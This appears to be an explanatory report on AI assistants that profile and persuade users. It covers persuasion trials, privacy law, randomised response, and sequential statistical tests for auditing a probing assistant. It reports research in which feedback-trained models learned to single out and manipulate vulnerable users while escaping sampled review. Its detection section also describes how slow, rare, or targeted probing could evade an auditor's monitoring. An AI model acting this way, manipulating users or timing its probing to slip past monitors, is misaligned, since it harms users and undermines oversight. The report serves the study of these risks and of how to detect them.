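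When the assistant had a neutral tone, these analogies reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. When it had a warm tone, with praise and emojis, the analogies didn't reduce its effect, but the warm, personalised assistant was no more persuasive than the plain one. The analogies made no detectable difference to decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget at first rejected it after talking to the assistant.

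In the longest of the three trials, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships once a day for five days. The chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile from a survey that took a median of 26 minutes, or no personal information.

Neither kind of information made people feel closer to the chatbot, regret sharing more, or accept more of the impossible suggestions that the researchers had included in a final task. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. But the version with conversation summaries had nothing to summarise yet, so in that group at least, what the chatbot knew can't have been the cause. The instructions about how to personalise replies may have been responsible.

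People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations seemed to reveal more as the week went on. They averaged 3.34 personal details per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the group without personalisation, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, a chatbot that remembers what a user said could learn about her faster, even if remembering doesn't make it more persuasive.

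### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments by another team in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. When that team added a group without personalised answers, it found no significant difference. Salvi's 81.2% has a similar weakness. People may remember it as the effect of personal information, but it mostly can't be separated from the effect of GPT-4.

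How relevant the information is probably matters too. Someone's age and income are good reasons to prefer one investment to another, so a model can make a better argument by mentioning them. A hobby has no bearing on a flood budget. The analogies made the assistant's answers about 21 words longer without adding any evidence, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that this diluted the arguments. Both assistants referred openly to the user's background, so openness alone can't explain why one gained influence and the other lost it.

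The investors were also choosing among three companies that the researchers had picked to be about equally attractive, so a small push could change how they ranked them. A trial with 240 participants can detect only fairly large effects, so those it does detect may be overestimates. The political trial by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a much more precise estimate, but in a setting where age and income may be less useful to the persuader.

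People's opinions of a chatbot don't reliably show whether it influences their decisions. The investors who received personalised arguments felt more influenced, yet rated the model no more trustworthy or correct than the other investors did. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving with the opposite pattern, in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. A company that checked only satisfaction scores could miss a real influence on decisions or infer one that didn't exist.

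### One useful bit

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a personalised system has more options than a generic one because it can vary its message from person to person. It concludes that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation helps and by how much. The answer depends on what the system knows about its user.

Suppose a shop's assistant is selling an extended warranty that costs more than it is worth. It can warn the customer about repair bills or offer a discount that ends today. Half of the customers are worriers and half are bargain hunters, and their chances of buying are:

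| Customer | Warning about repairs | Discount that ends today |
|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 30% | 10% |
| Bargain hunter | 10% | 30% |

If the assistant can't tell the two types apart, it sells the warranty to 20% of customers with either message. If it can, it sells to 30%, so one bit of information raises sales by half. A question that identifies the type 80% of the time provides only 0.28 bits, but it lets the assistant sell to 26% of customers. A customer's name and address would not increase sales if they gave no clue to her type.

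In general, if m is the message, T the customer's type and p(m, T) the chance that she buys, knowing the type is worth:

V = E[max p(m, T)] − max E[p(m, T)]

E is the average over customers, and max picks the best message. The left-hand term is the result of sending each type its best message, and the right-hand term is the result of sending everyone the single best message. In the example, V is 30% − 20%, or 10 percentage points.

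Knowing a customer's type has no value if the same message works best for everyone. If a list of impressive facts about the warranty persuaded 35% of both types, the assistant could use it on every customer without finding out their type. This may be why personalisation added so little in the political trial, where providing more facts worked well in general.

Information can also be accurate without being useful. Suppose nine customers in ten are worriers. Warning everyone about repairs now sells the warranty to 28%, and perfect knowledge of the types would raise this only to 30%. The question that is right 80% of the time still provides 0.10 bits, but it can't increase sales, because a customer whose answer points to a bargain hunter still has a 69% chance of being a worrier. An assistant that followed the answer anyway would sell to only 26%, fewer than if it ignored the answer. Personalisation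 can therefore backfire when a system relies too much on weak clues.

A few bits can thus matter more than a full profile, but the system has to know which ones. The company can't learn this by interviewing one customer. It would have to assign the two messages at random to many customers and compare the results. About 60 customers of each type per message would usually be enough to detect differences as large as these, but detecting an effect the size of the 0.43 points in the political trial would take many thousands.

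### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A system that knows which argument to use still needs an opportunity to use it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who used the researchers' chatbot for paid tasks and for their own purposes. After four weeks, the researchers gave some participants a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. To choose its side, the chatbot needed to know little more than whether the person supported or opposed the policy.

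Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation, in which a chatbot argued against the person's view, moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but each person averaged only two or three that mentioned basic income over the eight weeks. After five weeks, just a third of participants had seen a mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, and the share rose to 60%. If the whole effect came from the participants who saw a mention, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations per person.

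The trial did not compare personalised arguments with generic ones, so it can't show what a better user model would have added. It also covered a topic that people rarely bring up, whereas a customer who asks which washing machine to buy has already given the assistant an opening to sell her a warranty.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In most of these trials, researchers told the system to persuade. A system could also learn to manipulate users without being told to, if its developers reward it for pleasing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked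 a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

When 2% of users are vulnerable, there are only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether a given user is one of them. A model could therefore do serious harm with very little information, provided the signs of vulnerability were clear. The simulated users may have made those signs clearer than real people would.

Later work reproduced the targeting and showed that it depends on what information the model has about its users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trained models to satisfy a mixed group of simulated users, some of whom wanted approval for things that were their own fault. When users' traits were visible, the model again learned to treat users differently. When users' goals are hidden, as they usually are in empathy training, theory predicts that the model will settle on an average across all users. The result was a lower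 standard for everyone. Preventing a model from recognising different kinds of user may therefore stop it from singling out the vulnerable, but it won't stop it from flattering people if training rewards flattery.

Both studies used simulated users, and neither shows that any company's assistant does this. They do show how a system could come to change what it says in ways that work against the user, without anyone intending it. The trials with live participants provide much weaker evidence of harm. Neither the investors nor the people judging the flood budget had a wrong answer to choose, so changing their minds did not necessarily leave them worse off.

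### What users gain

The warranty calculation would also apply if the assistant were inviting people to a cancer screening. Some might respond to a message about catching the disease early and others to the offer of an evening appointment, and choosing the right message would then help them. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which tailoring the text to readers' characteristics and behaviour made it more effective at changing health habits.

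Asking about the user can also improve the service itself. In health screening, adaptive tests such as the one by Gibbons and colleagues spare patients most of the questions. In tutoring, the adaptive questions tested by Wang, Zollo and colleagues helped most in predicting unusual answers, which could show a teacher where a student has made an uncommon mistake. But that study did not test whether students learned more.

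Personalised conversations can also weaken false beliefs. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed participants' own conspiracy theories with them and reduced their belief by about 21% for at least two months. Every conversation was personalised, so the experiment can't show how much a generic rebuttal would have reduced belief. Still, GPT-4 needed information about which theory a person believed before it could argue against it.

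For recommendations, the benefit depends on how much the choice is a matter of taste. In the simulated bookings by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, giving the assistant a description of the customer's personality raised the share of successful restaurant bookings from 78.1% to 82.8%. For hotels, where customers mostly had fixed requirements such as the number of rooms, the share fell from 91.5% to 88.9%.

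Companies that run recommendation systems often measure success differently. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained on its users' behaviour. In one live test, this training increased the time people spent watching by 0.61% and the time they spent in the app by 0.30%. These figures would rise whether people were glad to have seen the videos or merely found them hard to stop watching.

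## Surveys and law: whether users can consent to being modelled

Informed consent means agreeing freely to something specific while knowing whatever matters to the decision. The woman in 90210 chose to tell her assistant her ZIP code, sex and date of birth, and she could see why it might need each one to advise her on check-ups. But she didn't know that the three together would probably identify her, so she can't have consented to being identified.

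Consent to giving each answer doesn't cover what the answers reveal together, because a combination can reveal something that no single answer does. For example, it takes both a woman's vote and her partner's to show whether they support the same party. If she checked what each question would reveal on its own, she would find nothing to object to.

The assistant can't ask about each combination of answers instead, because 20 answers can be combined in more than a million ways. The company also may not know which combinations are informative. It might discover a link between sleeping badly and falling into debt only after collecting data from many users, or when a newer model rereads old conversations. Users would therefore have to consent today to inferences that nobody can describe yet.

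One objection is that people draw inferences about each other in every conversation without asking. A hairdresser who hears about a customer's weekend may guess her age, her income and the state of her marriage. An assistant also has to make inferences to be useful. If a user wants help with an email asking for sick leave, the assistant should work out that she is ill and has a manager she doesn't want to annoy.

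But the hairdresser sees perhaps a dozen people a day, forgets most of what they said, and reveals a lot in return. A chatbot company can draw the same inference about hundreds of millions of people, keep it for years and test it against other users' data. The customer might notice the hairdresser's raised eyebrow, but a user usually can't see what an assistant has concluded about her. These differences are a good reason not to rely on ordinary manners to protect users, but they don't show that every inference needs permission. Doctors also learn far more about their patients than patients learn about them, and we deal with this largely by restricting what doctors may do with the information.

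### What users believe

Many users misunderstand what assistants remember. Zaman and Hoque cite research in which most people assumed sensitive details stayed within one chat session. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) confused different kinds of chatbot memory, and the paper argues that people who misunderstand the system can't give informed consent or control their data effectively.

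Inferences are harder to anticipate than memories, because the user never stated them. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 American adults could anticipate a language model's inferences. Each participant read four short, artificially generated online comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation. Every comment gave away one of the eight. Participants recognised it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They did best with location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst with occupation, at 21%.

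People who suspect everything do well on that measure, so the researchers also calculated a score that gave credit for ruling out the other seven attributes. The average was 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.5 for someone who rated every inference as unlikely. Participants may know their own messages better than a stranger's comments, but in ordinary use nobody tells them to look for clues.

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences about people from their own ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users judged 215 of the inferences. The users were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to know or use it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but less so with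 advertisers and other companies' apps. The study can't show how common these attitudes are, because it had only 18 participants, all willing to hand over their histories.

The survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that informed consent, anonymity and privacy were the only factors that affected how appropriate people found the sharing of chatbot data. However, people often lack the information to give informed consent. On average, respondents were unwilling to give chatbots access to their email, search history or device, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. Yet 47.0% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 35.3% had discussed their finances.

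There is little sign that existing controls make up for this. Wang, Taft and colleagues cite a study in which few people used chatbots' privacy settings and many misunderstood what deleting their data would do. Researchers have since put controls into the conversation. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) added a panel to a simulated ChatGPT that warned users before they sent a message and offered to anonymise it. All participants used the chatbot without the panel first, so practice could partly explain any change in their behaviour. *Disclose with Care* (2026) avoids this problem by randomly assigning 188 people to different versions of an interview chatbot, including one that offered AI help with editing. Both tools act on what users write, so they help most with details that users or the software recognise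 as sensitive.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), covers inferences as well as collected data. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, finances, interests or behaviour. Building a user model fits this definition even if the user volunteered every fact in it.

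Profiling does not always require consent, however. A company can sometimes rely on another legal ground, such as needing the data to fulfil a contract or having a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's. To process sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, a company generally needs explicit consent or must qualify for one of a short list of exceptions.

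Two of the GDPR's principles apply directly to probing. Data minimisation allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. An assistant that needs a woman's age to advise her on check-ups can justify asking for her year of birth, but not the day and month. Purpose limitation requires the company to specify that purpose and forbids later uses incompatible with it. A company should not use a date of birth given for medical advice to target advertisements. Both principles are weaker when the stated purpose is broad, though. If a company could define its purpose as "personalising the service", almost any question would be relevant.

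In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that ordinary facts can count as sensitive data when they allow sensitive inferences. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name, so the Court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data. The Court also warned that combining such facts can produce "a particularly detailed picture" of a person's private life.

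How far this ruling extends to chatbots is uncertain, because a spouse's name is much stronger evidence than most remarks in a conversation. The ruling covers data "liable to disclose indirectly" a sensitive fact, but sets no threshold for how probable the inference must be. If any data that slightly changed the probability of a sensitive fact were covered, a request for a low-sugar breakfast would count as health data, and so would a large share of what people type. A threshold near certainty would let a company build a revealing profile from many weak guesses that the ruling didn't cover.

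The GDPR may soon change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* announced that member states had agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which determines whether the regulation applies to a profile. The member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

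### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act mainly restricts what companies do with inferences. The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, stresses that its ban on harmful manipulation applies only if several conditions are all met. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these are:

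1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm.

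Identifying which customers were worriers raised the shop assistant's sales of overpriced warranties by half, but the assistant would probably fall outside both bans. A true warning about repair bills is not deceptive, being a worrier is not a listed vulnerability, and paying too much for a warranty may not be significant harm.

Some of the Act's other bans cover inferences. Its ban on social scoring includes "inferred or predicted" personality characteristics, but only when the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or happens in an unrelated context. Companies may not use AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans do not stop a chatbot from estimating the personality of someone using it at home. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the Act's bans may still be unlawful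 under the GDPR.

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added bans on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the same timeline, and do not concern user models.

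The Act defines informed consent only for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems. They must be told about every aspect of the test that is relevant to their decision. The Act gives ordinary users of a finished chatbot no equivalent right to approve what the chatbot infers about them.

### The United States

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. But federal law bans unfair and deceptive business practices in general, so regulators could act against a company that broke a promise not to profile its users. If the company made no such promise, they could act against it for inferring things about its users only if its conduct was unfair for some other reason.

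In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, one from each party, released a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A state law about what a chatbot may do with its users' data might survive, because it would arguably concern the use of AI rather than its development.

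States have continued to legislate. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump had warned them not to. State laws differ in whether they reach inferences:

| State law | Main relevant rule | Does it reach inferences? |
|---|---|---|
| California's consumer privacy act | Gives people rights over personal information that larger businesses hold about them | Yes, it lists inferences used to build a profile as personal information |
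| California's law on companion chatbots | Requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, and to have a plan for users with suicidal thoughts | No |
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | Restricts selling what users type or using it to target advertisements | Partly, because it restricts one use of them |

California's privacy act comes closest to the GDPR on this point, but it mostly lets people see, delete or restrict the sale of information a company already has. It doesn't generally require the company to ask people before drawing inferences about them.

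### Consent to a limit on what the system learns

Instead of approving questions, a user could approve a limit on what the system may learn. She might let her assistant find out her age but allow it to learn very little about her religion, whatever it asks. If A is the attribute and T is everything she writes, the limit could be:

I(A;T) ≤ b

Here b is the number of bits she allows. Because T includes all her answers, the limit covers combinations that nobody anticipated.

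However, a limit in bits can fail to protect the people who need it most. If one person in 1,000 has a certain illness, the uncertainty about whether a given user has it is only 0.011 bits, so even a limit of 0.1 bits would let the system find out for certain who is ill. Mutual information is an average, so learning a lot about the one person who is ill barely raises it when there is little to learn about the other 999. For rare attributes, it is safer to limit how much any answer can change the odds.

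Attributes also overlap. Anxiety and depression tend to go together, so a user who lets the system measure her anxiety precisely also reveals a good deal about her depression. Naming a forbidden attribute can reveal it too, because a woman who tells her assistant not to work out whether she is pregnant has given it a clue. A standard list of protected attributes for all users would avoid this second problem.

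Such a limit may also be stricter than some people want. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, some participants wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, while others accepted accurate inferences but wanted to restrict who else could use them.

### Deliberately unreliable answers

A method called randomised response can limit what a yes-or-no answer reveals. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In one version, the user tosses a coin that the questioner can't see. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails.

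Her answer is then true three-quarters of the time and false one quarter of the time. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the answer provides:

1 − h(0.25) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

A truthful answer would have provided one bit, so the system needs about 5.3 times as many questions to learn the same amount. Finding one person among everyone alive would take at least 175 answers instead of 33. For opinions, the increase is slightly smaller because people's answers are unreliable even without the coin. If 14.6% of answers are already wrong, the coin raises the error rate to 32% and cuts the information per answer from 0.40 to 0.09 bits. Learning 33 bits then takes at least about 360 answers instead of about 83.

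This slows the system down but doesn't stop it. At 11 seconds per question, 175 answers take just over half an hour. The system could also ask the same question 11 times. If the user tossed new coins each time, the majority answer would be right 97% of the time. To prevent this, her device would have to store the first randomised answer and reuse it whenever the question was repeated.

Even then, different questions can be about the same fact. An answer that is three times as likely to be true as false can multiply the odds of that fact by up to three, and further answers randomized by new coin flips can multiply them again. The table shows how sure the system could become if every answer supported the same conclusion.

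| Answers about the same fact | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27 | 96% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 243 | 99.6% | 20% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 98% |

A privacy budget limits the total privacy loss from a user's answers. In differential privacy, the mathematical theory behind such budgets, the privacy loss from an answer is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which it can change the odds. One coin-tossed answer has a privacy loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. The losses add up, and once they reach the user's budget, her device gives no more answers. With a budget of 1.1, the answers of someone with the one-in-1,000 illness could never make her look more than about 0.3% likely to have it.

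A system with a strict budget does best to ask very few questions and choose them well. If it spread a budget of 1.1 evenly over ten questions about the same fact, each answer could be true only 52.7% of the time. Together, the ten answers would provide at most 0.02 bits, a ninth of what one answer using the whole budget would provide.

Randomised response makes the service worse for the user. Personal advice usually requires true answers, so if her device randomised her answer to whether she is over 50, she could get the wrong list of check-ups. The method suits a company that wants to know about its users as a group. If 40% of answers are yes, the company can subtract the 25 points that would appear even if nobody's true answer were yes, double the remainder and estimate that the true share is 30%.

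### Why free text is harder

Free text has no opposite answer to substitute, and software that removes or replaces words has to find every clue. Wang, Taft and colleagues asked participants to rewrite the comments so that a language model could no longer infer the attribute. Although participants had been told which attribute it was, only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, found something to remove in 78% of the comments. Its rewrites of those comments worked 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% with vaguer wording.

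One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but a model could still infer Munich from the rest of the story. A participant prevented this by also removing the palace, the monarch and the ornate halls. Removing such details is acceptable in a ghost story, but someone who wants advice about a lease or a rash needs to keep them.

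To count a message against a privacy budget, the software would also have to measure how much the message reveals, which depends on who reads it. A program without information about hook turns would miss the clue that let GPT-4 place a writer in Melbourne. A newer model might find clues in old messages that the software missed when the user sent them. Full differential privacy would avoid this problem by making any two messages almost equally likely to produce the same altered text, but then the assistant could hardly tell what the user wanted. Monteiro and colleagues likewise conclude that neither redaction nor differential privacy can fully prevent unwanted inferences.

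A rule restricting the use of inferences would avoid the need to measure them. If a shop had to give every customer the same sales message, knowing who was a worrier would not help it sell warranties, however much its assistant had learned. But the rule would also prevent helpful personalisation, such as offering an evening appointment to someone who works during the day, unless it distinguished this from targeted selling. It would not protect a user from being identified from a stolen conversation.

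## Detection: theory and tests for spotting a probing assistant

A rule against unnecessary questions protects users only if someone can tell when an assistant breaks it. Users rarely notice skilful probing, but an auditor who reads the conversations could look for patterns in the assistant's questions. Adaptive questioning produces a detectable pattern because each question depends on the user's earlier answers.

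### How questions give away the answers

Suppose someone is thinking of a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and a questioner finds it by bisection, always asking about the middle of the remaining range. An eavesdropper hears the questions but not the answers. If the questioner asks "Is it at least 512?" and then "Is it at least 768?", the eavesdropper knows the first answer was yes, because after a no the questioner would have asked about 256. After hearing the tenth and last question, the eavesdropper has narrowed the range to two numbers.

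Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018), in *Private Sequential Learning*, asked how many extra questions it takes to find the number while hiding it from the eavesdropper. They place the target on a line from 0 to 1 and use three quantities:

- ε is the questioner's accuracy, the length of the interval in which they finally locate the target. In the example, it is 1/1024.
- δ is the observer's accuracy. The observer succeeds by guessing within δ/2 of the target.
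- L is the privacy level. The observer may succeed with a probability of at most 1/L, even if they know the questioner's method.

With δ = 1/8 and L = 8, an observer who heard none of the questions could succeed one time in eight by guessing, so hearing them must give no advantage.

| What the questioner has to do | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Find the target without hiding it | 10 |
| Hide it from an observer who must succeed for every possible target | 19 to 23 |
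| Hide a randomly placed target from an observer who must succeed on average | about 56 |
| Ask about every point in a fixed order | 1,023 |

The fixed list hides the target completely, because the questions don't depend on the answers. The worst-case figures come from these bounds on the number of questions, N:

log₂(δ/ε) + 2L − 4 ≤ N ≤ log₂(1/(Lε)) + 2L

Both logarithms equal 7 here. To reach the upper bound of 23, the questioner first asks 16 fixed questions, which mark out eight tiny intervals spaced evenly along the line. If the target is in one of them, the questioner has found it and uses the last seven questions for a sham search that turns left or right at random. Otherwise, the questioner uses them for a real search between two of the intervals. The observer can't tell which kind of search took place, so they can't rule out any of the eight intervals.

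This protection is weaker than it sounds. A randomly placed target falls in one of the tiny intervals less than 1% of the time (8/1,024), so an observer who guessed that the target was where the search ended would nearly always be right. Tsitsiklis and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

When the target is placed at random, the questioner needs a better way to hide it. The questioner can divide the line into eight parts with seven questions, then run the same seven-step search in all eight parts at once, which takes 7 + 8 × 7 = 63 questions in total. The observer sees eight identical searches, only one of which is in the part that contains the target.

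Xu (2019), in *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning*, proved that this multiplication by L is unavoidable when the questioner wants very high accuracy. The proof uses an observer who guesses each location with probability proportional to the number of questions asked near it. A search that closes in on its target puts many questions near it, so this guess works well unless the questioner also asks many questions elsewhere. At the accuracy in the example, however, Xu's lower bound is negative, so it rules nothing out.

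Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, closed most of this gap. Their estimate for a random target is:

N ≈ log₂(1/(Lδ)) + L log₂(δ/ε)

This gives the 56 questions in the table. They also prove that at least 39 are necessary, while the worst-case range stays at 19 to 23. According to their analysis, the questioner needs to hide the search only once it is close to the target. If the observer had to locate the target to within 1/256 of the line instead of 1/8, the first five questions could be plain bisection, and the estimate would fall to 21. If some answers are wrong, the same pattern holds, up to a factor that depends on the error rate.

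### What carries over to an assistant

An auditor wants to know whether an assistant is seeking a trait at all. The auditor may also be able to read the user's answers as well as the questions, in which case hiding the trait's value would be pointless. An assistant that asked everyone the same 1,023 personal questions would reveal nothing about each user's answers to an eavesdropper who saw only the questions, but an auditor could easily tell that it was probing.

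An assistant that hid a question about income among decoy questions about religion, health and marriage would only look more suspicious. To avoid detection, it would have to hide its probing among questions that the task needs, or probe rarely.

Adaptive questions depend on earlier answers, and the auditor can still test for that dependence. For example, two scripted users could make the same request about a train ticket, with only one mentioning that she lives alone. If the assistant's later questions to the two users differ across many such pairs, it is using the detail to choose what to ask. That alone doesn't prove probing, because a friendly assistant may also ask about anything a user mentions.

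### Scoring a question

To build a statistical test, the auditor first needs a score for each question. Let A be a list of personal attributes, N what the task needs to know about the user, and h the conversation so far. A question with answer Y then scores:

s(q) = H(A | N, h) − E[H(A | N, Y, h)]

This score is the expected information gain about the attributes, beyond what the necessary facts would reveal. For the woman who asked about check-ups, asking for her year of birth scores zero because the advice required it, while asking for her full date of birth scores 8.5 bits.

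Someone has to decide what information the task needs. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the least personal information a prompt can contain without making the response less useful. An auditor could similarly delete one of a user's answers and check whether the assistant's help gets worse. The auditor would also have to try other possible answers, because a question like "Are you allergic to penicillin?" is necessary even if the user says no and the advice stays the same.

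The auditor then flags every turn that scores above a threshold, which must be set separately for each kind of attribute. A birthday provides 8.5 bits, while a good question about a personality trait provides only about a third of a bit, so a single threshold high enough to ignore small talk about birthdays would miss a whole personality test.

### A running test

Suppose that an ordinary assistant gets flagged in 15% of turns and a probing one in 50%. These rates are assumptions for the sake of the example. The auditor starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after every turn:

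- After a flagged turn, they multiply it by 0.50/0.15, or 3.33.
- After any other turn, they multiply it by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59.
- If the score reaches 1,000, they raise the alarm.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s. If the turns are independent and the 15% figure is correct, an ordinary assistant has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the auditor keeps watching. Six flagged turns in a row would set it off.

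Write p₀ for the ordinary rate, p₁ for the probing rate and α for the permitted chance of a false alarm. The average number of turns before a probing assistant sets off the alarm is about:

n ≈ ln(1/α) / [p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

The denominator is the average growth per turn in the logarithm of the evidence score. For a rate of 50%, it is 0.337, so the test takes about 20 turns (6.91/0.337). If probing raises the rate only to 20%, the denominator falls to 0.009 and the test takes about 760 turns.

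The auditor won't know the probing rate in advance, so they can run four tests, each assuming a different rate, and average the evidence scores. If one of the four rates is right, detection takes about 20% longer than it would if the auditor knew the rate.

Mistakes in flagging make the test longer. If a language model does the flagging, catches 80% of the unnecessary personal questions and wrongly flags 5% of the other turns, a test that would take 20 turns without mistakes takes about 36, and one that would take 760 takes about 1,400.

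A wrong baseline is more dangerous, because it can lead the test to flag honest assistants. In the test for a rise to 20%, evidence builds up against any assistant with a true rate above about 17.4%. If ordinary assistants that give dating advice have a rate of 18%, the test will eventually flag all of them. The test for a rate of 50% is much less sensitive to this error, since its evidence grows only when the true rate is above 31%. To detect slight probing, auditors would therefore need a precise baseline for each kind of task.

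A test for probing would also have to allow for follow-up questions, which tend to come in clusters. Six flagged turns in a row are weaker evidence of probing if they all follow from one remark about a divorce.

Ordinary assistants may ask fewer questions than the example assumes. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise when a request is ambiguous but rarely ask for clarification. A low baseline would make probing easier to spot. If probing raised the rate of questions from 2% to 7%, the test would need about 180 turns to detect it, compared with 760 for a rise from 15% to 20%.

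### The race between learning and detection

An assistant that probes less frequently takes longer to catch and can ask more questions before the test raises an alarm. The table counts only the flagged questions beyond those an ordinary assistant would have asked.

| Share of turns flagged | Average turns before the alarm | Extra questions by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 7 |
| 35% | 57 | 11 |
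| 25% | 204 | 20 |
| 20% | 764 | 38 |

If the assistant halves its rate of extra questions, the test takes roughly four times as long, so the assistant can ask about twice as many extra questions before the test detects it. The slowest assistant in the table asks nearly 40 extra questions before it sets off the alarm, and an adaptive test could describe ten personality traits with 40 questions.

Identification takes even fewer questions. Three were probably enough to single out the woman in 90210, and no test based on the rate of questions could detect probing that soon without many false alarms.

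A chatbot that probes for personality in every turn does worse. It sets off the alarm after six turns, and at the rate GPT-4 achieved in the trial by Peters and colleagues, it would have learned only about 0.3 bits about all five traits by then. Monitoring a single conversation can therefore catch hurried attempts to measure someone's personality, but not patient ones or quick requests for identifying facts.

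### Why pooling conversations helps

If an assistant probes everyone at the same rate, the auditor can combine the evidence from all its users. A hundred users with eight turns each provide 800 turns, enough to detect a rise from 15% to 20% in the share of turns that contain a question. By then, the assistant has asked each user an average of 0.4 extra questions. If the auditor watched only one user, the assistant could ask that user 38 extra questions before the auditor detected the same rise.

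Pooling works badly if the assistant singles out a few people, as Williams and Carroll's models did. If an assistant probed 2% of its users at a rate of 50%, the overall rate would rise only from 15% to 15.7%. Detecting that would take about 36,000 turns and an extremely precise baseline.

Separate tests for each user work better in this case. To watch 1,000 users with a total false-alarm risk of 1 in 1,000, the auditor must raise the alarm threshold from 1,000 to a million. But the evidence grows exponentially, so for a user whom the assistant probes at the 50% rate, the wait only doubles, to about 41 turns. An auditor could run both kinds of test at once.

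Pooling also requires someone to examine many people's private conversations. Software on each user's device could avoid this by scoring the turns itself and reporting only whether it flagged one. For more protection, it could randomise the report with coin tosses, as in surveys on embarrassing subjects. Detecting the rise to 20% would then take about 4,900 reports instead of 760, each on one randomly chosen turn from a different user.

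### Audits that count questions

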